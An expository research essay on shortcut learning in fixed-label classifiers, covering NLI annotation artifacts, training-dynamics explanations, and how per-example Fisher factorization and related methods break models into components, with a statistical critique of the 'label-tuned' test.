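# Task factors and shortcuts in the learned components of fixed-label classifiers

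## Background: labels, learned components and shortcuts

A fixed-label classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns each input one label from a set fixed in advance. The main example will be a model that labels film reviews "positive" or "negative". Some classifiers are purpose-built, but a general language model can do the same job. In *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, Matena and Raffel (2023) give a small language model a review followed by the word "Sentiment:". The model assigns every entry in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. They keep only the probabilities for "Negative" and "Positive" and rescale them to sum to one.

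A fixed-label classifier can score well on a test without responding to what its designers care about. Researchers therefore try to break the model into learned parts and check whether each part reflects something the task is about or a coincidence in the data that leads to right answers.

### Label, prediction and reason

Suppose a reviewer writes that they were excited to see a Morgan Freeman film but fell asleep immediately. The people who built the dataset set the correct label, which is negative. The prediction is the model's output, and the reason for it is whatever in the review and in the model's internal processing led to that output. The model might predict "negative" because the reviewer fell asleep, or because the review names Freeman, if the training reviews that mentioned him were mostly negative. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues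 (2023), calls this the difference between the "what" and the "how" of a problem, and ordinary accuracy measures only the "what".

The sleepy review comes from *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, in which Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted actors' names as misleading cues. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, on 24,862 reviews. In about 0.3 per cent of these, they inserted the name of one of two actors, one who appeared only in positive reviews and one who appeared only in negative reviews. They then tested the model on about 10,000 separate reviews, each in three versions: with the original actor's name, the "positive" actor's name and the "negative" actor's name. The model's accuracy, in per cent, was as follows.

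| Correct label | Original name | "Positive" actor | "Negative" actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.1 | 96.8 | 54.3 |
| Negative | 69.9 | 33.4 | 87.4 |

The gains matter as much as the obvious losses in two of the cells. Putting the "negative" actor into negative reviews raised accuracy by more than 17 points without making the model any better at reading reviews, but someone who saw only those reviews would have concluded that it had improved.

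### Components and top examples

A component is a learned part of the model, together with a score for how much that part matters on each example. The part may be a single neuron, a direction in activation space (a pattern among the numbers the model computes while processing an input), or a direction in parameter space (a combination of changes to the numbers that training adjusts). A component's top examples are the inputs with the highest scores, and people usually guess what the component does by reading them.

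Matena and Raffel extracted 512 components from their film-review classifier. The top examples of one include "slightly disappointed", "disappointing to a certain degree" and "falls somewhat short", so a natural guess is that it represents mild disappointment. Component 20 scores highest on praise for someone's contribution to a film, usually a director's or an actor's. Label and prediction sometimes differ even among its top examples. The model predicted "positive" for all 128, but the correct label was positive for only 121.

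The guess about the theme can also be wrong, or at least incomplete. Matena and Raffel wrote new reviews that seemed to fit component 20, with lavish praise for Tarantino, Streep and others, and some of these scored exactly zero. The examples where a component is strongest are therefore not enough to establish the rule for when it is active.

Eshuijs and colleagues studied a different kind of component, the attention head, which moves information between positions in a text. One head in GPT-2's eleventh layer attended more to the planted names than to random ones, and pushed the output towards the label that went with the name. That head's role is not in dispute, because the researchers planted the cue themselves. Component 20 is harder to judge because 106 of its 128 top examples contain both a name and praise for a director, and only the praise bears on whether a review is positive.

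### Task factors, heuristics and shortcuts

A task factor is a property of the input that is relevant to the correct label, given what the task is meant to measure. For example, praise for the acting is a task factor in film reviews. A heuristic is any rule the model uses to reach a prediction, sound or not. A flawed heuristic gives the wrong label for some of the inputs the model applies it to. A shortcut is a heuristic that relies on a cue that correlates with the label in the data but is not what the task is meant to measure.

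Flawed heuristics and shortcuts overlap, but neither category contains the other. The rule "if the reviewer mentions disappointment, predict negative" is flawed because it fails on a reviewer who expected to be disappointed and wasn't, but it isn't a shortcut because it uses a task factor. The rule "if this actor appears, predict negative" is a shortcut because it relies on the actor's presence, which isn't a task factor, even if the actor appears only in bad reviews in the dataset and the rule never makes a mistake there.

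Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, make the same point formally. For a given task, they mark some input features as relevant to solving it in the intended way. Any correlation, even a perfect one, between the label and a feature outside that set is spurious, and a model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on such a correlation. Some spurious correlations exist in the world; for example, waterbirds spend more time near water. Others come from how people gathered the data, as when only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature.

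Whether a component is a shortcut depends on the purpose people choose for the task. Water in the background of an image is a spurious cue if the task is to sort birds by anatomy, but it is the relevant feature if the task is to sort them by habitat, in which case anatomy is the spurious cue. Inspecting the model alone therefore cannot show that a component is a shortcut, because someone must also specify the task's purpose.

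### Why the data cannot settle which rule a model learned

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difficulty with a toy problem. A small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures every star sits at the top right or bottom left, and every moon at the top left or bottom right. The moons are also smaller. At least three rules therefore fit the data:

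- classify by shape, which is what a person would do;
- count the white pixels, since stars have more of them;
- go by position.

All three rules give the correct label for every training picture. Training adjusts a network according to the gap between its outputs and the correct labels, and that gap is zero for all three. Nothing in the pictures or the labels shows that shape is the intended rule.

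Testing on held-out pictures from the same source doesn't reveal a network's reliance on position, because position is linked to the label in those pictures too. Geirhos and colleagues' network passed such a test, but it fell to random guessing when they moved the stars and moons to other places. Randomising the sizes would expose a pixel-counting rule in the same way. Tests that edit inputs build on this idea.

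The toy problem also suggests how top examples can mislead. If a component in this network responded to anything bright in the top right corner, its top examples on the original pictures would all be stars. They would share one correct label, so a researcher reading them might conclude that the component recognised stars, even though it was tracking position.

Classifiers also learn shortcuts outside toy problems. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to combine that with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

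### Natural language inference and its known cues

Much of the evidence on shortcuts in text comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, "contradiction" if it must be false, and "neutral" if it could be either. Most of the early work uses two large datasets. SNLI takes its premises from image captions, and MultiNLI (also called MNLI) covers more genres.

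Paid crowd workers wrote the hypotheses, and their habits left clues to the labels. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that negating something was a quick way to write a contradiction, so words such as "nobody", "no" and "never" became strong signs of that label. They also trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The task makes no sense without the premise, but the classifier still labelled 67 per cent of SNLI correctly, compared with 34 per cent for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI it reached about 53 per cent.

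The cue persists because people still use the dataset. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, counted 1,784 SNLI training hypotheses containing "nobody is", all labelled as contradictions. They make up only about 0.3 per cent of the training pairs, so a cue can be perfectly reliable but rare. A newer model scored 61.6 per cent when given only the hypothesis and 89.4 per cent when given both sentences.

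These figures show that the cue is available, but not that a model with access to both sentences depends on it. Gururangan and colleagues also have some evidence of dependence. The best of three models they retested scored 93.4 per cent on the SNLI pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and 72.7 per cent on the rest. They warn against treating every easy pair as worthless, however. A hypothesis that replaces "dog" with "animal" is a valid inference even though it contains a telltale word.

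Word overlap is the other well-known cue. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models were predicting entailment whenever all the hypothesis's words appeared in the premise. This rule correctly predicts that "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but it wrongly predicts that "The actor was paid by the judge" entails it too. In MNLI's training data, they counted 2,158 cases that support the rule and 261 that contradict it, so learning a more accurate rule would reduce a model's training error only slightly.

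They then built a test set, HANS, in which half the pairs break the rule or one of two narrower versions of it. Four models that did well on the ordinary MNLI test mostly scored below 10 per cent on those pairs, where guessing would score 50 per cent. All four models date from 2019 or earlier, so their scores are little guide to how current systems behave. The cues are still useful because researchers know exactly what they are and can check whether a method for finding shortcuts detects them.

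### Why training often favours the simpler cue

A model often relies on a shortcut and ignores a task factor that predicts the label equally well. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues in which each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to predict the label. Every network they trained relied on the digit, and replacing the photograph did not change the predictions. However, the 2026 paper reports that a spectral analysis that keeps only the top-ranked features can find networks that do use the photographs. A network may therefore retain some information about a cue that seems to have no effect on its predictions.

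Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, explain the preference mathematically. They use the neural tangent kernel, which measures how a training step on one example changes the model's output on others. The kernel splits into patterns across the examples, each with an eigenvalue $\lambda$. In the idealised case of a very wide network and a squared-error loss, the error along each pattern shrinks like $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $t$ the training time, so the network learns patterns with large eigenvalues first.

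Lim and colleagues work out which patterns have large eigenvalues in linear networks trained on clustered data. When the cluster centres have similar magnitudes, the eigenvalue grows with the cluster's share of the training data. If 95 per cent of waterbird photographs have water behind the bird, the patterns tied to that large group are learned sooner than those tied to the few waterbirds on land.

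The head start would matter less if the other patterns eventually caught up. They don't fully. When the cluster centres are at right angles to one another, the final weight on the pattern for cluster $k$ has the size

$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k m_k}{V + \pi_k m_k^2},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data, $m_k$ the distance of its centre from zero and $V$ the average variance within clusters. Set $m_k$ and $V$ to one. A cluster with 45 per cent of the data gets a weight of about 0.31, and one with 5 per cent gets about 0.05. If $V$ is zero the shares cancel and the imbalance disappears, so the lasting influence of the majority pattern depends on the scatter within the clusters.

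Lim and colleagues also distinguish a feature's predictability, how well it matches the correct label, from its availability, how closely it lines up with the patterns a network learns first. On two image datasets, a standard image network favoured labels with lower predictability and higher availability. This fits the theory, but they chose the "shortcut labels" by looking at the network's predictions, so it is not a fully independent test. The proofs cover only linear networks on clustered data.

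*Position* (2026), a paper calling for more study of training dynamics, raises the possibility that training favours frequent patterns, and only appears to favour simple ones because frequent patterns tend to be simple. Lim and colleagues' result is consistent with this, since their eigenvalues depend largely on how much of the data shares a feature.

The amount of data matters as well. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as finding the shortest description of the training labels. A rule costs $L$ bits to state, plus $D$ extra bits per example for its imperfect predictions, so over $N$ examples its total is $L + ND$. A shortcut with a small $L$ wins on small datasets. A more complex rule that predicts better overtakes it once

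$$N > \frac{L_{\text{complex}} - L_{\text{shortcut}}}{D_{\text{shortcut}} - D_{\text{complex}}}.$$

On handwritten digits with misleading colours and watermarks, the switching points this theory predicted correlated at 0.976 with those of real networks. However, the networks moved gradually from one rule to another, and the theory assumes that the rules share no features.

For the stars and moons, the formula's denominator is zero because position predicts the training labels as well as shape does, so more pictures of the same kind would never make the switch worthwhile. Extra data can also lead networks to rely on a shortcut. In Marty and colleagues' watermark experiment, networks relied on the digit's shape at moderate dataset sizes but stopped relying on it at larger ones, once they had enough examples to memorise the watermarks.

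## How a classifier is broken into components

A network that sorts stars from moons could use both shape and position, with each increasing its confidence. Similarly, a complaint about boredom and an actor's name could both make a classifier more likely to label a review "negative". Methods for extracting components differ in whether they allow for such combinations, which affects what the components look like.

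### One factor or several

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) borrowed two terms from genetics. A prediction is monogenic if a single factor in the model determines it, as a single gene determines cystic fibrosis, and polygenic if several factors contribute.

Michaud and colleagues infer that polygenic predictions are common by comparing language models of different sizes. If predicting a particular word takes one skill, the error on that word should drop sharply at the size where models first acquire the skill. This happened for some words, but for most the error fell at several sizes, as it would if several skills contributed. They acknowledge that the same curves would appear if models improved smoothly and had no discrete skills, so the evidence is only suggestive.

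### The per-example Fisher matrix

Matena and Raffel designed non-negative per-example Fisher factorization (NPEFF) to allow for several factors per prediction. It relies on how a model's predictions change when its parameters change slightly. If a certain small parameter change would alter the predictions on two reviews but leave most others as they were, the model probably uses some of the same internal processing for both reviews.

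The per-example Fisher matrix records these sensitivities for one input $x$:

$$F(x) = \sum_y p(y|x)\, g_y g_y^T, \qquad g_y = \nabla_\theta \log p(y|x).$$

Here $p(y|x)$ is the probability the model gives to label $y$. The gradient $g_y$ has one entry per parameter, the rate at which the log-probability of $y$ changes with that parameter. Multiplying $g_y$ by its transpose gives a square matrix with a row and a column for every parameter, and the sum averages these matrices over the labels.

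The matrix is useful because it predicts how far a small parameter change $\delta$ will move the label probabilities. The usual measure of that movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. For small changes,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\theta+\delta}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^T F(x)\,\delta.$$

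The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) uses the same approximation to explain natural gradient descent, a training method that measures the size of a step by how much it changes the model's predictions.

The correct label does not appear in $F$, because the average uses the model's own probabilities. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, warn against a popular substitute, the "empirical Fisher", which uses only the gradient for the label recorded in the dataset. Despite its name, the empirical Fisher is not a sample estimate of $F$, since the recorded label is not drawn from the model's probabilities. Using it can produce worse training steps than ordinary gradient descent, even on a simple regression problem.

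Leaving out the correct labels has another advantage. If a component's top examples share a correct label, the extraction method cannot have produced that agreement by using the labels.

### From matrices to components

The main film-review experiment used SmolLM2, a language model with 360 million parameters, so the full Fisher matrix $F$ would have on the order of $10^{17}$ entries. Matena and Raffel instead store a much smaller matrix $G$ with one row per label. The row for label $y$ is $\sqrt{p(y|x)}\,g_y$, so $G^T G$ equals $F$ exactly.

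Each row is still too long to store for tens of thousands of reviews, so Matena and Raffel compress it to 16,192 numbers with a random projection. They multiply the row by a random matrix that is mostly zeros, with a few entries of 1 or −1. Random projections roughly preserve the inner products between vectors, and the later steps depend on the gradients only through inner products, so the scores should be about the same as without compression. Matena and Raffel prove this for the ideal case in which the projection preserves inner products exactly.

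They also normalise each matrix by dividing it by its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Without this step, a few unusual examples with very large matrices would dominate the result. A normalised matrix still shows which parameter changes matter most on an example, but it no longer shows how easily the prediction moves overall, so a review that the model is almost certain about counts as much as one on which it is undecided.

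The last step looks for a set of components that can rebuild all the matrices:

$$\min_{W,\,h}\ \sum_i \Big\| F_i - \sum_j W_{ij}\, h_j h_j^T \Big\|_F^2 \quad \text{with } W_{ij} \ge 0.$$

$F_i$ is the normalised matrix for example $i$, $h_j$ is a direction belonging to component $j$, and $W_{ij}$ is the score of component $j$ on example $i$. NPEFF represents a polygenic prediction by giving several components positive scores on the same example. Scores cannot be negative, so one component cannot subtract what another has added.

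The algorithm alternates between multiplying each score by a ratio that improves the fit and keeps the score non-negative, and taking a small gradient descent step on the directions $h_j$. A score that reaches zero stays there, because every later update multiplies it. If the directions are still random when the scores start changing, the scores can all fall to zero. Matena and Raffel therefore update only the directions for the first 1,000 steps, then update both for 3,000 more.

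For the film reviews, this produced a score for each of the 512 components on each of 60,000 reviews, and a direction for each component in the compressed space. Matena and Raffel recover the corresponding direction in the model's parameter space using compressed sensing, which can reverse a random projection if most entries of the original vector are close to zero. They expect most entries to be close to zero because each component should involve only a small share of the parameters. Researchers can then change the model's parameters along the recovered direction and see which predictions change.

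In a separate run fitted to 30,000 reviews, 512 components left about 39 per cent of the matrices' squared norm unexplained on those reviews and 40 per cent on unseen ones. With 2,048 components, the figures fell to 32 and 36 per cent. Adding components also divides the model's behaviour more finely, since a general component tends to split into several narrower ones.

The components also depend on the random starting point. Matena and Raffel ran the film-review decomposition from five starting points and paired up the most similar components across runs. With 32 components, the scores of paired components had an average cosine similarity of 0.83 (identical scores would give 1). With 512, the average was 0.61 for the scores but 0.85 for the directions. The general character of a decomposition may therefore be stable even when a particular component would not reappear in the same form on a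 second run, so conclusions that depend on a single component call for caution.

### A worked case with two cues

A model with two parameters shows what the scores mean. Let $x_1$ be 1 if a review contains a negative word and 0 otherwise, and let $x_2$ be 1 if it contains a low numeric rating such as "2/10". Logistic regression predicts "negative" with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta^T x}}.$$

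The gradient of $\log p$ is $(1-p)x$, and the gradient of $\log(1-p)$ is $-px$. Putting both into the definition gives

$$F = p(1-p)^2 xx^T + (1-p)p^2 xx^T = p(1-p)\,xx^T.$$

This is one example's contribution to the standard Fisher information for logistic regression. *A modern maximum-likelihood theory for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2018) sums these contributions over a whole dataset.

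Suppose both parameters equal 1 and a review contains both cues. Then $p$ is about 0.88 and $p(1-p)$ is about 0.105. If the first parameter increases by 0.1, the formula predicts a KL divergence of 0.00052, and the exact value is 0.00051.

Now take three reviews and fix two components at the single-cue directions, $h_1 = (1,0)$ and $h_2 = (0,1)$. Normalising removes the factor $p(1-p)$.

| Review contains | $x$ | Normalised $F$ | Score on $h_1$ | Score on $h_2$ | Squared norm unexplained |
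|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative word only | (1, 0) | $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Low rating only | (0, 1) | $\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | (1, 1) | $\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For the third review, the squared error is

$$(0.5-w_1)^2 + (0.5-w_2)^2 + 2(0.5)^2.$$

Setting both scores to 0.5 removes the first two terms. The last term comes from the off-diagonal entries, which neither component can reproduce, so half of the squared norm remains.

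Those entries record how the cues combine. Raising one parameter and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't change the prediction on the third review, so the true matrix gives zero for that change. The matrix rebuilt from the two components gives a positive number. The scores correctly show that both cues matter to this review, but they don't show that the cues can offset each other.

NPEFF would have to learn the two directions from the reviews, and the best fit would not separate the cues cleanly. If it fitted two components to these three reviews, each direction would tilt about 10 degrees towards the other, because that lowers the total squared error from 0.5 to about 0.31. The component for negative words would then also respond slightly to ratings. A third component pointing along $(1,1)$ could bring the error to zero, but the review with both cues would then have its own component,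 and its scores would no longer show that it shares a cue with each of the other reviews.

### What the alternatives take in and what they lose

Matena and Raffel compare NPEFF with G-NPEFF, a variant that needs less computation, and with four other decompositions. The times below are for computing each method's input for one example, with SmolLM2 classifying a user's request as one of 151 intents.

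| Method | Input for each example | What it can lose | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPEFF | Gradients for all labels | Overall sensitivity; how factors combine | 8.0 |
| G-NPEFF | Gradient for the predicted label | Factors that favour other labels | 1.6 |
| Gradient clustering | Gradient for the predicted label | All but one factor per example | 1.6 |
| Singular value decomposition of gradients | Gradient for the predicted label | Factors that overlap | 1.6 |
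| Sparse autoencoder | Activations | Which information affects the prediction | 0.003 |
| Singular value decomposition of activations | Activations | Overlapping factors, and which information affects the prediction | 0.003 |

**Gradient clustering** groups examples whose gradients point in similar directions. Michaud and colleagues introduced it to find skills in a small language model, using 10,000 words that the model predicted correctly and with high confidence. In most of the clusters they inspected, the examples all had the same predicted word, but usually for a coherent reason. Other clusters captured more abstract rules, such as continuing a numbered sequence. The method assumes that each prediction involves only one skill, which they call "likely unrealistic".

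In the worked case, the review with both cues is equally close to the other two, so clustering groups it with one of them arbitrarily. The centre of that cluster then lies between the single-cue direction and the combined direction.

Clustering also treats opposite gradients as far apart. Two reviews that share a cue but receive different predictions can have gradients that point in nearly opposite directions, which puts them in different clusters. Sign doesn't matter in NPEFF, because $hh^T$ is the same for $h$ and $-h$. A single NPEFF component can therefore be active on reviews with either prediction, while a single gradient cluster is very unlikely to include both.

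**G-NPEFF** uses the same factorization as NPEFF, but its input is the gradient for the predicted label alone. Matena and Raffel report that the two methods give similar results when there are few labels. With two labels they should be equivalent because, as in the logistic regression, both labels' gradients are multiples of one vector, and normalising removes the multiple. Any differences between their results on film reviews must come from the random starting points, the projections or rounding, so G-NPEFF, which needs less computation, is enough for that task.

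With three or more labels, the Fisher matrix is no longer equivalent to a single gradient. In a task with ten topics, the matrix can combine up to nine independent directions, whereas a single gradient supplies one. For example, the model may assign a question about what footballers should eat to "health", with "sports" close behind. The gradient for "health" combines everything that raises or lowers that label's probability into one vector. The Fisher matrix also includes the gradient for "sports", so a factor that favours "sports" is more likely to appear as a component.

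A method that uses gradients can allow more than one factor per example. In *Gradient Atoms*, Rosser (2026) wrote the training gradient of each of 5,000 instruction–response pairs as a combination of a few directions, or "atoms", from a set of 500. The clearest atoms corresponded to kinds of task, such as arithmetic or correcting grammar. However, only 43 atoms had a coherence above 0.1, where coherence is the average cosine similarity between the gradients of an atom's top 20 documents. Rosser regards most of the rest as noise or as overly broad mixtures.

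An atom with low coherence can still be useful. One for bulleted lists had a coherence of only 0.103, but moving the model's parameters along it raised the share of answers with bullets from 33 to 94 per cent.

A **sparse autoencoder** is trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few active features. Matena and Raffel used the activations at the last position of each prompt and allowed 32 features to be active at a time, so this method also permits several factors per example. Collecting the training data takes little compute, because activations require only a single forward run of the model.

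The drawback is that activations contain everything the model represents at that point, including information that doesn't affect the label. For example, a feature might track the name of a film's director even though the classifier's output doesn't depend on the director. The feature's top examples would share an obvious theme but wouldn't help explain how the model classifies reviews. The method also provides no direction in parameter space.

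Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, arguing that activation-based methods approximate a network with simpler functions of a different form, which makes their explanations hard to connect to the parameters that do the computing. They instead split each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces. They train the pieces so that few are necessary on any one input and the others can be removed, even in combinations chosen to do the most damage, with little effect on the output.

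Bushnaq and colleagues applied this method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Their pieces, together with a small remainder, add up to the model itself, whereas NPEFF's directions describe only how sensitive a model's predictions are to changes in its parameters.

**Singular value decomposition.** This standard technique finds the directions, all at right angles to each other, along which a set of vectors varies most. On the three normalised gradients from the worked case, the first direction is $(1,1)$, up to scaling, and the second is $(1,-1)$. The first means "either cue" and the second means "the negative word rather than the rating". Neither corresponds to a single cue, even though two of the three reviews contain only one cue. The scores can also be negative, so a component has two opposite sets of top examples, and it isn't obvious which set to interpret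 it by.

### When training on labels can recover the underlying factors

All these methods assume that the model has learned separable factors in the first place. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, prove when training a classifier on labels would make it do so. They suppose that a list of numbers $z$, the underlying factors, describes each input. For a film review these might include how bored the reviewer was and whether a certain actor appears. The basic result rests on four assumptions:

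- A fixed, continuous and invertible function turns the factors into the input, so the input loses no information about them.
- The true label probabilities are $p(y|z) = \mathrm{softmax}(W^* z)$. Each label gets a score that is a weighted sum of the factors, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities.
- The classifier computes a representation of the input with $m$ dimensions, by any continuous function, and then scores the labels with weighted sums of those dimensions.
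- Training finds the best possible solution for the whole population of inputs, and not just for a finite sample.

Let $n'$ be the number of independent combinations of factors that affect the label probabilities. If $m$ is at least $n'$, then in the best solution the part of the representation that affects the prediction must equal $Az$ for some fixed matrix $A$, so it mixes the factors only linearly. If $m$ is smaller than $n'$, the best solution generally distorts the factors nonlinearly. In simulations with $n' = 8$, nonlinear encoders did better than linear ones when the representation had fewer than eight dimensions. With eight or more, both fitted almost perfectly.

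Zhou and Klindt give two ways to recover separate factors from a linear mixture. In the first, each unit of the representation encodes exactly one factor. This requires as many units as factors, no negative factors or activations, and a preference for small activations among equally good solutions. The factors must also follow exponential distributions for each label, and the spread of the data must meet further conditions. In simulations, moderate departures from several of these conditions did little harm, but allowing negative factors made the result substantially worse.

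The second way, which is closer to the approach used in sparse autoencoders, assumes that at most $k$ factors are active on any input and that no two such sets of values $z$ produce the same combined measurements $Az$, so $Az$ determines $z$ uniquely. But a researcher who has only the activations must also estimate $A$. When Zhou and Klindt tried this on simulated data, the recovered factors had a correlation of about 0.86 with the true ones if one factor was active at a time, and the correlation fell as more became active.

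The number of labels limits how many independent combinations can be learned. Adding the same amount to every label's score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so $c$ labels allow at most $c-1$ combinations. If there are more factors than combinations, the second route also needs $n'$ to be at least $2k$. With ten topics, there are at most nine combinations, so at most four factors could then be active per question.

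In this theory, a classifier trained with only two labels, "positive" and "negative", could reach the best possible solution without separating negative words from bad ratings. Sentiment depends on a single total, and a bad rating can shift that total by exactly as much as a negative word does.

A recovered factor could also be a shortcut, because anything that affects the label probabilities in the data counts as a factor under the theory. The theory also does not help when two factors always vary together, as shape and position do in the stars-and-moons pictures. Its proof requires the combinations of factors in the data to span every dimension.

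The limit for two labels is less severe for a model like SmolLM2, which learned to predict the next token from a vocabulary of many thousands before it was restricted to two answers. Learning to predict text could have taught it far more factors than sentiment labels could. This would have to be tested, because nobody has shown that ordinary text meets the theorem's assumptions.

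## Flawed heuristics that fail the label-tuned test and shortcuts that pass it

After extracting a few hundred components, researchers have to decide which ones reflect the task. Matena and Raffel call a component label-tuned if its top 16 examples all have the same correct label. A component can fail this test because it corresponds to a heuristic that the model uses but that sometimes gives the wrong label, so a search for only label-tuned components would miss it. The test can also pass a component that tracks a shortcut, because the shortcut's cue matches the label throughout the dataset.

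### Heuristics that are usually right

One component in the film-review experiment scores highest on remarks about running time, such as "seems twice as long as its 83 minutes". Reviewers who mention a film's length are often complaining, so these remarks are reasonable evidence of a negative review. However, the 16 top examples also include "its three-hour running time plays closer to two", which is praise. The test requires all 16 to have the same correct label, so the component fails, however much the model relies on it.

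Matena and Raffel acknowledge that genuine factors can fail in this way. A simple calculation, which is not in their paper, gives a rough estimate of how often. Suppose a heuristic always predicts the same label and is right on a share $p$ of the component's top examples, independently for each example. The probability that all 16 top examples have that label is $p^{16}$. The table also covers a looser rule, at least 12 out of 16, which Matena and Raffel use in a separate analysis.

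| Share of top examples the heuristic gets right | Probability that all 16 agree | Probability that at least 12 agree |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.85 | above 0.999 |
| 95% | 0.44 | 0.999 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.98 |
| 70% | 0.003 | 0.45 |

A heuristic must be right about 96 per cent of the time to have an even chance of passing the strict test. One that is right 90 per cent of the time is often useful, but a component that implements it would fail the test about 80 per cent of the time.

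McCoy and colleagues' counts from MNLI's training data give some real values of $p$. Their word-overlap heuristic is right in 89 per cent of the cases where it applies. A narrower version requires the hypothesis to be an unbroken run of words from the premise, and the narrowest requires it to be a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause. Both narrower versions are right in about 95 per cent of the cases where they apply. Suppose a component followed one of these rules exactly and its top examples were a random draw from the relevant cases. It would pass the test with probability 0.16 for word overlap and 0.41 for either narrower version.

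Small changes in what the model has learned can shift these figures considerably. In 133 of the 261 cases that contradict word overlap, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, as with "I don't care" and "I care". McCoy and colleagues suggest that a model might handle these with a separate negation rule. Word overlap would then be right in 94 per cent of the remaining cases, and the word-overlap component would pass with probability 0.40, even though the model would be no better at distinguishing who did what to whom.

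Either result of the test would mislead a researcher about word overlap. If the word-overlap component passed by luck, the researcher would count a shortcut as a task factor. If it failed, the researcher would overlook a rule that models seem to have relied on heavily. BERT, a language model from 2018, got none of the pairs right when McCoy and colleagues swapped the subject and object.

A component can also fail the test when the model makes no mistakes. NPEFF ignores the sign of a direction, so one component could respond to both low and high numeric ratings, such as "2/10" and "9/10". Ratings are a task factor and the model might use them correctly, but the component's top examples would have mixed labels.

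At the other extreme, a heuristic that is always wrong can pass. If the model predicts "positive" for 16 reviews that are all negative, the correct labels still agree. Something like this happened in the film-review experiment, where Matena and Raffel found many components tuned to one label and to the opposite prediction. With no worked examples in its prompt, the model got only 63.8 per cent of the reviews right. They then built a simple classifier that added up the scores of the components tuned to each correct label (by the 12-out-of-16 rule) and chose the label with the larger total, and it got 88.7 per cent right. The model's components evidently distinguished good reviews from bad ones, but the model was poor at turning that distinction into the right answer. A label-tuned component may therefore carry useful information that the model misuses.

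### How many components pass by chance

With two equally common labels, 16 unrelated examples all agree with probability $2 \times (1/2)^{16}$, or about 1 in 33,000. Among 512 components unrelated to the label, the expected number of passes is 0.016, so chance is hardly a concern. Under the looser 12-out-of-16 rule, which keeps most flawed heuristics, the probability rises to 0.077 and the expected number to about 39. That many false passes may be acceptable when a classifier adds up hundreds of components, because individual mistakes can cancel out, but it makes the rule a poor basis for a claim about any single component.

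The strict test can pass many meaningless components when one label is much more common than the other. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, use CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which 85.1 per cent of the training images are labelled "non-blonde". The probability that sixteen random portraits are all non-blonde is 0.076, so about 39 of 512 meaningless components would again count as label-tuned, this time under the strict rule.

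These calculations also treat the 16 examples as separate pieces of evidence, but they usually aren't, because a component's top examples tend to resemble one another. The film-review dataset contains overlapping fragments of the same reviews. For one component, the five top examples that Matena and Raffel list come from two sentences, one about "a fascinating glimpse of urban life" and one about "a lively and engaging examination". Fragments like these will usually share a label.

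Suppose the top 16 examples were four groups of four near-copies, with one label per group. A heuristic that is right 90 per cent of the time would then pass with probability 0.66 instead of 0.19, and the expected number of chance passes among 512 components would rise from 0.016 to 64. Overlap therefore makes the test easier for flawed heuristics to pass and much less effective at screening out coincidences. Removing near-copies before counting would help, but examples can share a label for less visible reasons. For instance, the top examples for a component that responds to an actor's name might all be reviews of a single film that most critics disliked.

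A heuristic's mistakes also tend to cluster. Word overlap fails on particular sentence constructions, so its component could look nearly perfect or nearly useless depending on whether those constructions score highly on it. Component 20, for praise of directors and actors, has seven negative reviews among its top 128 examples. Sixteen examples drawn at random from the 128 would all be positive with probability 0.38, but the actual result depends on where the seven negative reviews rank.

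### Shortcuts that match the label throughout the data

Matena and Raffel write that label-tuned components "by definition correspond to meaningful task-relevant factors". This is true only if "task-relevant" means only that the components agree with the labels in that dataset. Suppose every waterbird photograph in a collection has a watermark and no landbird photograph does. A component that responds to the watermark will pass the test, as one that responds to position does with the stars-and-moons pictures, and so will a component that responds to webbed feet. Looking at the top 1,000 examples wouldn't separate the two, because the watermark matches the label on every image.

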